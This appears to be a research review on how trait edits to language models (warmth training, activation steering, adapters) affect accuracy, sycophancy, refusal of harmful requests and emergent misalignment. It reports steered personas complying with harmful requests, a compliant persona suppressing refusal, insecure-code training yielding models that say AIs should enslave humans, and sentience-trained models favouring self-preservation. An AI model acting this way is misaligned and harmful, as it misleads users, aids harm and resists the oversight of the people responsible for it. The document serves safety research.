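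### Whether warmth and sycophancy are one thing

The error rates don't support treating warmth and sycophancy as a single trait. A warm model that tells a sad user the Earth is flat is being sycophantic, but warm models also made more errors when the user had stated no belief to agree with. In the analysis of wrong beliefs, they made 6.8 points more errors than the originals on plain questions and 11 points more when the user stated a wrong belief, so about three-fifths of the gap was already present on plain questions. For example, when asked whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B replied that many of them sometimes do. The warm Mistral model began its answer to a trivia question by thanking the user for a correction the user hadn't made.

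Sycophancy also has parts, and in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated false agreement, sincere agreement and praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that answers 5 is agreeing falsely. Calling the user brilliant counts as praise, whatever answer the model gives. The team used only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They calculated a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour and steered with it. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

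| Behaviour steered | Qwen3 30B: its own change | Qwen3 30B: largest other change | Llama 3.1 8B: its own change | Llama 3.1 8B: largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Sincere agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The results convincingly separate praise from false agreement, because both started low and either could have risen with the other. They are less convincing on whether sincere agreement is separate from false agreement, because a single direction for agreeing with the user could have produced the same figures. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so sincere agreement could not rise when the team steered false agreement up, and false agreement could barely fall when they steered sincere agreement down.

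A harder test avoids this problem because both rates could rise or fall. On questions about common misconceptions, unsteered Qwen agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering false agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it did sincere agreement, and steering sincere agreement changed it 2.9 times as much as it did false agreement. The two are therefore partly separate, though less so than the table suggests.

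These results show that a researcher can change how much a model praises users without changing how often it agrees with false claims. Ordinary warmth training may still change both, since warm answers in human writing may combine them.

More agreeable personas are often more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness on a questionnaire, then responded in character to opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" Agreeableness and agreement with the user correlated at 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was significantly positive in nine of the 13 models, but it was −0.48 in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B.

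A correlation of 0.87 can still go with a small effect. On a scale from 0 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees), Llama's characters averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a character one standard deviation more agreeable scored only about 0.87 × 0.08 = 0.07 higher. Llama scored 0.36 without a character, which was higher than 99% of its characters, so giving it even an agreeable character usually made it disagree more. Part of the correlation also comes from how agreeableness was defined, because avoiding conflict counts as agreeableness on the questionnaire. The prompts were about opinions, so agreeing with the user wasn't necessarily a factual error.

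Making a model less agreeable about opinions needn't make it contradict true statements. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward roles such as Skeptic and Judge, using directions that other researchers had extracted for general role-play. On philosophical questions, the critical roles achieved an average of 68% (Gemma) and 98% (Qwen) of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a direction built for that purpose. Qwen steered toward Skeptic or Judge still gave the correct fact in response to eight true and eight false claims. This is a small test, but a model that rejected every claim would have failed it.

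### Damage from too strong an edit

A trait edit can lower accuracy in at least three ways. It can damage the model generally, which calls for a weaker edit. It can make the model play a character who gets things wrong, which calls for a better description of the character. It can also favour one aim over another when the two conflict, which calls for examples that satisfy both.

General damage is easiest to see in activation steering, where a researcher can raise the strength step by step. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, punctuation habits, and the personas of pirates and public figures. A judge model scored the answers for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

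As steering strength increased, expression of the target behaviour rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at high strengths. The target behaviour probably declined at higher strengths because incoherent text can't express a personality. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Calculating the steering direction from more examples let the researchers steer harder before quality collapsed.

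Coherence starts to fall well before the trait score peaks, so a developer who chooses the steering strength with the highest trait score will already have lost some of it. Bas and Novak's steered personality traits scored an average of 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. But across all 50 behaviours, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Adding several trait adapters at large scales also reduced accuracy on exam questions.

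A model can even score high on a trait when most of its answers are invalid. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, steered an 8-billion-parameter model toward neuroticism with a difference-of-means direction. Its neuroticism score rose from 0.21 to 0.93, but the score counts only valid answers, and the share of valid answers fell from 96% to 14%. In one invalid answer, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck. Steering away from neuroticism also reduced the share of valid answers, to 28%. Since the share fell sharply in both directions, neuroticism can't be the reason.

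As another check, Kelkar and colleagues tested random vectors. On Qwen, these reduced sycophancy by an average of between a third and a half as much as the critical roles did, so some of the apparent benefit of the Skeptic role may come simply from disturbing the model. On Gemma, random vectors had much less effect.

### Characters who make mistakes

A model told to be careless should make careless mistakes. *BIG5-CHAT* tested this in 2024 by giving Llama 3 70B Instruct high or low levels of each Big Five trait and measuring its reasoning. The scores are averages over tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning and a test of common misconceptions. The unedited model scored 54.5. "Preference training" means DPO, which *Persona Cartography* also used.

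| Trait (high / low) | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

Conscientious models reasoned better than careless ones with all three methods, and agreeable models did better than disagreeable ones with two of the three. *BIG5-CHAT* points out that conscientious people also tend to do well on reasoning tasks.

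The supervised results contain a lot of drift. All ten fine-tuned versions beat the original, including the careless one, mainly because commonsense scores rose from 54 to between 73 and 80. Training may have made the models answer in the form the test expected, since short dialogues for opposite traits can't have taught all ten better common sense. The 4-point difference between the conscientious and careless versions is therefore a better estimate of the trait's effect than the 6-point gain over the original.

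The results for the prompted models show that one score isn't enough to tell why accuracy fell. Telling the model to be careless cut its mathematics score from 59.8 to 32.1, which fits a careless character, while telling it to be conscientious cut the score only to 53.2. But on general reasoning, the conscientious prompt lowered the score from 54.0 to 36.2, more than the careless prompt, which lowered it to 42.6. A conscientious character has no obvious reason to know less, so the prompt must have interfered in some other way.

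These results also limit what the warmth study implies about agreeableness. On common misconceptions, the original model scored 58.6 and all ten fine-tuned versions scored lower, but the agreeable version (54.4) did better than the disagreeable one (51.6). Agreeableness in these dialogues evidently doesn't have the same effect as a close friend's reassurance, at least when there is no mistaken user to please.

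Zhang and colleagues studied social abilities using a more selective edit, which, like the value-steering method SAS, works on sparse features of the model's activations. For each trait, they picked one feature and steered along it in both directions. The table shows the share of questions the model got right after steering for agreeableness.

| Ability | Less agreeable | Unsteered | More agreeable |
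|---|---|---|---|
| Managing anger | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Showing social warmth | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| Creative skill | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Managing details | 54% | 50% | 37% |
| Organisational skill | 64% | 55% | 45% |
| Regulating goals | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreeableness helps a model handle conflict and slightly impairs self-directed tasks, as it does in people. Their results only partly support the benefit, because lowering agreeableness made the model much worse at managing anger but raising it brought no improvement. Some of the tests also seem to have been very small, since the scores for organisational skill match 7, 6 and 5 correct answers out of 11. The losses on self-directed tasks are more consistent. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain them, because lowering agreeableness slightly raised the same scores.

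### Telling the kinds of loss apart

No single score can show which kind of loss has occurred, but three comparisons together usually can.

| Comparison | General damage | Error-prone character | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the opposite edit, or a random one of the same size | Accuracy falls again | Accuracy holds or improves | Accuracy holds or improves |
| Ask the edited model to drop the character and just be correct | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy may recover |
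| Compare questions where the aims conflict with questions where they don't | Accuracy falls on both | Accuracy falls on both | Accuracy falls mainly where they conflict |

The cold control and the steady scores on ability tests are evidence that warmth training did not cause general damage, except perhaps in Llama 8B. The accuracy gap was larger when users were sad or mistaken, which points to a conflict between warmth and accuracy, because a correction is most likely to feel unkind in those cases. But those cases added only 4 or 5 points to the gap. The other 7 points appeared on plain questions, including trivia, where a correct answer would have been just as friendly as a wrong one.

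One explanation for those 7 points is that the models learned to play a close friend chatting from memory, and so take less care over facts. One test would be to ask a warm model the same trivia question with an instruction to give only the correct answer. If accuracy recovered, the model would still have the knowledge, and playing the character would be what lowered its accuracy. The ability tests are weak evidence for this, since the warm models kept their knowledge when they had to answer in a fixed format. But those tests also used different questions and sampled answers less randomly, so the format may not explain the difference.

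Warmth and accuracy might not have to conflict in a model, even if they conflict in its training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on disagreements that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist's responses. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) examines a related idea by comparing training data that is warm throughout with "no-tone" and "adaptive" versions. It also tests system prompts that ask for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones. If a model trained on selectively warm examples comforted users as well as the warm models did, and was as accurate as the original, the loss of accuracy would be due to the examples rather than to warmth itself.

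## How trait edits change refusal of harmful requests

An assistant should refuse to help with fraud or violence whatever its personality, but trait edits often change how reliably it refuses. Raising agreeableness with an adapter made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests, while fine-tuning for cooperation made three models comply with more. Activation steering has produced some of the largest changes. Because refusal can be measured in a model's activations, researchers can also investigate why these changes happen.

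### The refusal direction

Refusal has a direction in activation space, much as a trait does. Arditi and colleagues found it in 2024 by difference of means, using harmful and harmless requests. If r is this refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then the refusal reading of an activation h is:

refusal reading = h · r

A model is more likely to refuse when its activation has a larger dot product with the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1. Steering with strength α along a trait direction v changes this dot product by α(v · r). If v also has length 1 and its cosine with r is −0.2, steering with strength 5 lowers the dot product by 1, making refusal less likely even though the edit was meant to change only the trait.

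The model's refusals depend on this reading. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) disrupted the connections that produce it in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the model's preference for refusing collapsed. Restoring the reading, a single number, recovered 94% of the loss. Disrupting randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. One direction still doesn't capture everything about refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses eleven refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B.

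A trait edit can disturb refusal if its direction overlaps with r. Later layers could also mix the trait with refusal, as they can mix two orthogonal traits. Steering in any direction may also weaken refusal somewhat. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), even steering toward the JSON data format weakened refusal.

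### Twenty-five personas, prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata* compared prompting and steering on the same Big Five personas. Ten of its 25 personas were high or low on one trait, ten combined several traits, four represented the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and one was neutral. The researchers prompted four models with each persona, once with a short description in the system prompt and again with five harmless example exchanges added. They also steered the models toward every persona except the neutral one.

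The models then answered about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, finance and privacy. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The experiment had 5,568 judged conditions, each combining one model, persona, method and area in one run. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the 24 personas except in the first column.

| Model | Neutral persona | Description | Description and examples | Steering |
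|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

A developer who tested only descriptions would rate Llama the safest of the four. Under steering, it was by far the least safe.

When personas were described in the prompt, their risk rankings were largely similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Careless and psychopathic personas ranked near the top, and agreeable ones much lower. This ranking did not carry over to steering. On Llama, the persona that was both conscientious and agreeable gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests when described in the prompt and 82% when steered, the highest rate of any steered persona. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted version declined, while the steered version called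 plagiarism a vital part of academic work and offered strategies.

Steering had little effect on Gemma. Every steered persona gave between 9.5% and 11.7% unsafe answers, so their safety ranking means little. *Persona Non Grata* reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between Llama and Gemma under steering, but the correlation calculated from its results for individual personas is only about 0.24. The larger Qwen model gave between 1.5% and 5.2% unsafe answers, and its conscientious and agreeable persona was the safest. The smaller Qwen model varied more, with 24% unsafe answers for that persona and 45% for a competitive achiever, which was conscientious, extraverted and disagreeable.

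### Controls for the strength of the edit

To check whether steering looked more dangerous than prompting on Llama only because it was a stronger edit, the team varied the steering strength for five personas. At every strength, ranking the personas by unsafe answers gave opposite orders under steering and prompting. The reversal was clearest at the weakest strength (rank correlation −0.90), where steering produced fewer unsafe answers overall than prompting.

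The team also had a judge model rate how strongly three personas came across in answers to everyday questions, then chose the steering strength that best matched the prompts. At that strength, the conscientious and agreeable persona still rose from 4% to 82%, while the careless persona fell from 41% to 30%. The conscientious and agreeable persona had the loosest match, but its gap of 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2 seems too small to explain such a large reversal.

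The persona's high score on Llama is better supported than its first place, because high openness alone reached 81%. The persona's lead may also partly reflect stronger steering, since steering toward two traits adds two directions together, which here pushed the activations about 1.7 times as far as one direction would.

A similar reversal appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons step by step before answering. It gave unsafe answers 6% of the time when prompted to adopt the conscientious and agreeable persona, and 60% of the time when steered toward it. Another reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B, showed no clear reversal.

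It is harder to say why Gemma and the larger Qwen model were so stable. Their refusal behavior may be robust to the edit, or the edit may have barely changed their personality. The team matched steering strength to prompting only on Llama, then used the same nominal strength on the other three standard models. Because activations differ in size between models, that strength may be large for one model and negligible for another.

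### A partial explanation from geometry

On Llama, the conscientiousness direction had the most negative cosine with the refusal direction, and only neuroticism had a positive one. The table lists these cosines beside the percentage of unsafe answers for each single-trait persona.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Prompted high | Prompted low | Steered high | Steered low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
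| Openness | −0.09 | 11 | 11 | 81 | 41 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 5 | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 6 | 21 | 48 | 63 |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 3 | 11 | 72 | 45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 31 | 6 | 9 | 63 |

Across the five traits, the cosine predicts the high-minus-low difference between the last two columns well (the correlation is about −0.97), though five points are very few. Steering conscientiousness up was much riskier than steering it down, and the reverse was true of neuroticism.

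Overlap with refusal can't explain why steering in both directions made Llama less safe. Steering toward low conscientiousness should raise the refusal reading and make Llama safer than its neutral version, but unsafe answers rose from 3% to 30%. Using the same split as for drift in the adapters, the two directions average about 53% unsafe answers, and the direction of the trait moves that figure up or down by about 24 points. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from disturbing Llama at all. *Persona Non Grata* doesn't report a test with random directions, which would have checked this directly.

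The geometry also does not explain the differences between models. In Qwen3.5 9B, all five cosines had the same signs as in Llama, yet steering toward high conscientiousness produced only 3.5% unsafe answers.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, then tested them on harmful requests with and without wording designed to get around refusals. With one such wording, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction strongly predicted the effect on compliance in five models, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations are based on only about nine steering directions per model.

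The meaning of a behaviour was a poor predictor of how steering toward it would affect refusal. Steering toward coordination with other AIs, which a safety researcher might worry about, made the models refuse more harmful requests. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

Li and colleagues then removed the overlap with refusal from each steering direction, which shrank the effects on compliance by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore explains only part of those effects. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) restored much more of the lost safety by removing a component they had trained for the purpose. The cosine is also an unreliable warning sign, since Ong and colleagues found that it did not predict changes in refusal in a set of models that included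 the same Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A persona that keeps refusal from being expressed

If overlap explains only part of the effect, a persona might act on refusal later in the model's computation. To test this, Zhong and Li (2026, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward a compliant persona and gave them 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97% to 2% for Llama and from 69% to 32% for Qwen.

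Zhong and Li conclude that the persona can't simply be cancelling the refusal signal, because the compliant direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen. Their experiments on restoring refusal are better evidence for this than the cosines are. Even a small overlap can have a large effect if the steering is strong enough, and *Persona Non Grata* uses a similar cosine, −0.16, to explain the danger of conscientiousness.

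| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 97% |
| Compliant persona | 2% |
| Persona, with the refusal signal strengthened early | 3% |
| Persona, with the refusal signal strengthened late | 43 to 66% |
| Persona, with its component removed where it was added | 97% |
| Persona, with its component removed slightly later | 86% |
| Persona, with a random component removed | 2% |

Strengthening the refusal signal before the persona took effect had no effect on refusals, but strengthening it afterwards restored many of them. This suggests that the model still forms a signal to refuse, but the persona stops it from reaching the answer.

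The return to 97% is not very surprising, because removing a component where it was added nearly undoes the edit. The 86% result is more informative, because the model had already done some computation with the altered activations before the component was removed. Removing a random component at the same point restored nothing, so the recovery depended on removing the persona direction specifically.

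Zhong and Li's experimental design partly determines where the persona appears to interfere with refusal. They added the persona after the stage at which refusal normally forms, so it had little chance to interfere earlier. A persona that comes from a prompt or from training is present throughout the network and could act at other stages.

It's also doubtful that this counts as spillover. The compliant persona was defined by instructions to answer fully, contrasted with instructions to withhold information and refuse, so a model that fully adopted the trait would have to refuse less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a persona can suppress refusal than of the side effects of an ordinary trait such as agreeableness.

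The link between persona and refusal also appears in larger models. In examples from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers while playing hostile characters, and steering it back toward its default Assistant persona turned some of those answers into refusals.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model that stops refusing harmful requests doesn't always comply with them. With the compliant persona, only 42% of Llama's answers were unsafe according to at least one of two automatic judges. Another 56% were neither refusals nor unsafe, and Zhong and Li describe these as typically incoherent or off topic. The model's answers to 50 harmless questions all remained coherent, so the edit had not damaged it in general. Perhaps the refusal signal was too weak to produce a proper refusal but still strong enough to disrupt a harmful answer.

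The 56% probably overstates how often the model was incoherent, since this category includes every answer that fits neither of the other two. Unedited Qwen had 26% of its answers in the same category, and a working model is unlikely to be incoherent that often. Some of those answers may have been refusals that the keyword search missed.

The automatic judges also differed so much on harm that a study's conclusion would depend on which one it used. When the researchers strengthened Llama's refusal signal early, Llama Guard 3 classified 98% of the answers as unsafe. GPT-4o gave the same answers an average rating of 0.01 for usable harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3.

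The main results in *Persona Non Grata* come from Llama Guard. Three people labelled 100 of its answers, but the reported figure measures how well they agreed with each other, which they mostly did, and not how well they agreed with Llama Guard. Llama Guard also matched the majority verdict of three automatic judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of those judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, though these cases were harder than usual because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Judging errors could therefore have inflated the 82% for the conscientious and agreeable persona. They could explain the whole rise from 4% only if the false alarm rate differed enormously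 between prompted and steered answers, and the published examples show real compliance.

### Why refusal needs a new test for each model and method

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of editing agreeableness on refusal depended heavily on the editing method. Describing the trait in a prompt left the share of unsafe answers near the neutral level, training it with an adapter reduced compliance with harmful requests, and steering toward it produced 72% unsafe answers. The adapter experiment used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

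The everyday meaning of a trait is most useful for predicting the effects of prompts, but even for prompts it can give the wrong prediction. Gemma gave unsafe answers 12% of the time with a conscientious and agreeable persona and 15% with a calm persona, but 48% with a persona that had all three traits.

Training can have the opposite effect to steering. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable by training them to reject 66 statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary disturbed their activations. Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero, although none of the training statements mentioned a harmful request.

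Training on the reversed traits, or on randomly shuffled answers, also reduced compliance with harmful requests to 5% or less. Those versions lost much more general ability than the version trained on the intended good traits. The meaning of the traits therefore seems to have affected how much ability the model kept more than whether it became safer. The intended version also refused 66% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 53% before training.

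The effect doesn't vary consistently with model size either. Among the Qwen 2.5 models in the audit by Li and colleagues, steering changed refusal more in the larger ones, whereas in *Persona Non Grata* the 27-billion-parameter Qwen was affected less than the 9-billion one. Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and most of it comes from single questions instead of long conversations.

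A developer who has tested refusal with a persona set by a prompt has to test it again before using steering or fine-tuning to produce the persona, or before moving the persona to another model. Refusal also has to be retested with preventative steering, even though that method is meant to limit unwanted traits. The test should include ordinary harmful and harmless requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous. People should also read a sample of the answers, including some that the automatic judge rated safe.

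## What wide changes from narrow training suggest about how character is organised

Some of the widest spillover comes from training that doesn't target a trait at all. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When a user asked the model for its thoughts about AI, it answered that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Nothing in the meaning of insecure code implies a wish to enslave humans, so the effect is a useful test for theories of how a model's traits are connected.

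### Training on insecure code

The training data paired 6,000 coding requests with answers that consisted only of code containing a vulnerability. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. Neither the request nor the answer mentions security.

After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. The team also asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge model score the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team selected questions likely to elicit revealing answers, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

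Training on secure code did not make the model misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The second result is especially informative because only the requests differed from those in the original insecure-code training, while the answers stayed the same.

Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models did become broadly misaligned but usually still refused such requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change.

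Training on lists of numbers can also make a model misaligned. Researchers told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on the results without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The copy gave misaligned answers mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. Tests that use an ordinary question format can therefore understate the change.

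Emergent misalignment doesn't happen in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it was worse in larger ones. Incidental features of the data also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the resistance models seemed to develop to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment came mostly from differences in answer length. It disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths.

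### Villains, sarcasm and a missing assistant

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of it on wrong advice in eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, and the copies became misaligned too. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

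The team split the models' activations into about 2.1 million sparse features, picked out the 1,000 that had become most active after training, and steered with each one. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

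Several of the other strong features represent sarcasm or satire, and different features produced different faults. The toxic persona feature made the model suggest illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a satire feature increased them. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be a mixture of several bad characters, in proportions that depend on the training data.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. Weakening the assistant character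 apparently isn't enough to make a model misaligned.

Retraining can also remove the broad change while leaving some of the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the resulting model was more likely than the first to keep writing insecure code.

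### Claims of consciousness and old names for birds

Training data doesn't have to be harmful to cause a wide change. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to claim that they were conscious, and the models took on preferences that the training had not taught them. Similarly, in the experiment with 24 traits, fine-tuning models to claim sentience also made them favour self-preservation.

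This case is less surprising than the one with insecure code, because many people would make the same connection. For the same reason, it gives little evidence about which explanation is right. A model would produce this result whether it was adopting the character of a conscious machine or repeating an association from philosophy and science fiction.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a stranger example. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The training had evidently shifted the model toward the persona of someone living in the 19th century.

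### Four explanations

Marks and colleagues explain such results by persona selection. A model learns to imitate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict an example's effect, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

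Bayes' rule gives a rough version of this idea:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (chance that A gives this answer) / (chance that B does)

Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being a saboteur and a 99% chance of being a careful programmer. If a saboteur would slip a flaw into the code half the time and a careful programmer 1% of the time, one flawed answer raises the chance of a saboteur from 1% to about 34%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have written it, and the chance would have stayed at 1%. These numbers are invented, and training adjusts weights gradually rather than doing this calculation, but the effect should be similar.

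Correlation in the training text is a simpler explanation than a character. If two features often occur together in human writing, training a model to produce one will make the other more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned this way when they predicted that warmer models would contradict users less. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found some support for a source in the training text. They traced features that control misalignment in four open models to web documents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

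A third possibility is that many traits share a few internal dimensions, so moving one trait moves the others. *The Assistant Axis* had three models play 275 roles and analysed the average activations for each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The largest component ran from roles such as reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard and ghost, and the default Assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end. A similar analysis of 240 traits put "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

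Steering a model along this axis can directly cause spillover across several Big Five traits. The researchers steered two base models toward the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models used more words for agreeableness. Gemma also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, while Llama used fewer for openness.

The last explanation, loosening, is that further training of any kind may wear away the assistant character that post-training gives a base model. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this happens when a model is trained on insecure code. In one test, the base model and the insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the ordinary assistant model gave it a much lower one. Qwen's drift toward its base version in the 24-trait experiment also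 fits this explanation.

### Curt answers and dishonesty

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on curt answers such as "Clause 4 is bad. Don't sign." Afterwards, the assistant is also less honest and claims to have read attachments it never opened. In a second version of the training, each request gives a reason for the curtness, such as "I'm about to board, so keep it to one line." The developer then tests both trained assistants on ordinary requests without such a reason.

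| Explanation | Why honesty falls | What else should change | When the training requests state the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Curt answers suggest someone who can't be bothered, and such people cut corners | Less care for the user, less diligence | Honesty should hold up, because a short answer is now considerate |
| Text correlation | Curt writing often leaves out doubts and qualifications | Anything else that is common in curt writing | Honesty should still fall, unless short answers to hurried people are different in the training text |
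| Shared dimensions | Curtness and dishonesty lie toward the same end of an axis | Other traits on that axis, in roughly fixed proportions | Honesty should fall only as far as the model still moves along the axis |
| Loosening | Any further training weakens the Assistant's habits | Other assistant habits, toward the base model | Honesty should fall about as much, if the amount of training is the same |

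The developer could also train a third copy on long, courteous answers. If loosening is the cause, this copy should also become less honest, which the other explanations give no reason to expect. To test for a shared dimension, the developer could train a copy to be less honest and see whether its answers become curter. That result is less likely given the 24-trait experiment, in which the effects of fine-tuning were mostly asymmetric.

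A model already tends to give short answers to people in a hurry, so it has less to learn from the second version of the training, which states the reason, and its weights probably change less. All four explanations would then predict a smaller loss of honesty. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to train both versions until their weights had changed by about the same amount.

Text correlation and persona selection are also hard to tell apart. If the correlations depend on who is writing and why, they amount to knowledge about characters, and the two explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions differ more clearly when a model learns about a character without seeing examples of its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on English statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as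 Pangolin, the model wrote in German. A simple association between styles of writing can't explain this result, because the training contained no German answers.

### How the evidence divides the explanations

The experiment with requested insecure code is the closest real counterpart to the curtness example, and it favours persona selection. The training answers were the same whether or not the user had asked for insecure code, but the model became broadly misaligned only when the user hadn't. (Developers now use this effect deliberately, in a method called inoculation prompting.) Simple versions of text correlation and loosening predict a broad change in both cases, although the complication about smaller weight changes applies here too.

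Giordani offers further evidence that the request matters. He compared the gradients, the weight changes that training on each example would produce, and found that requested and unrequested insecure code often pushed the model in unrelated or opposite directions. But he first subtracted an average from the gradients, which can exaggerate the contrast. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The difference in behaviour that Betley and colleagues measured is stronger evidence.

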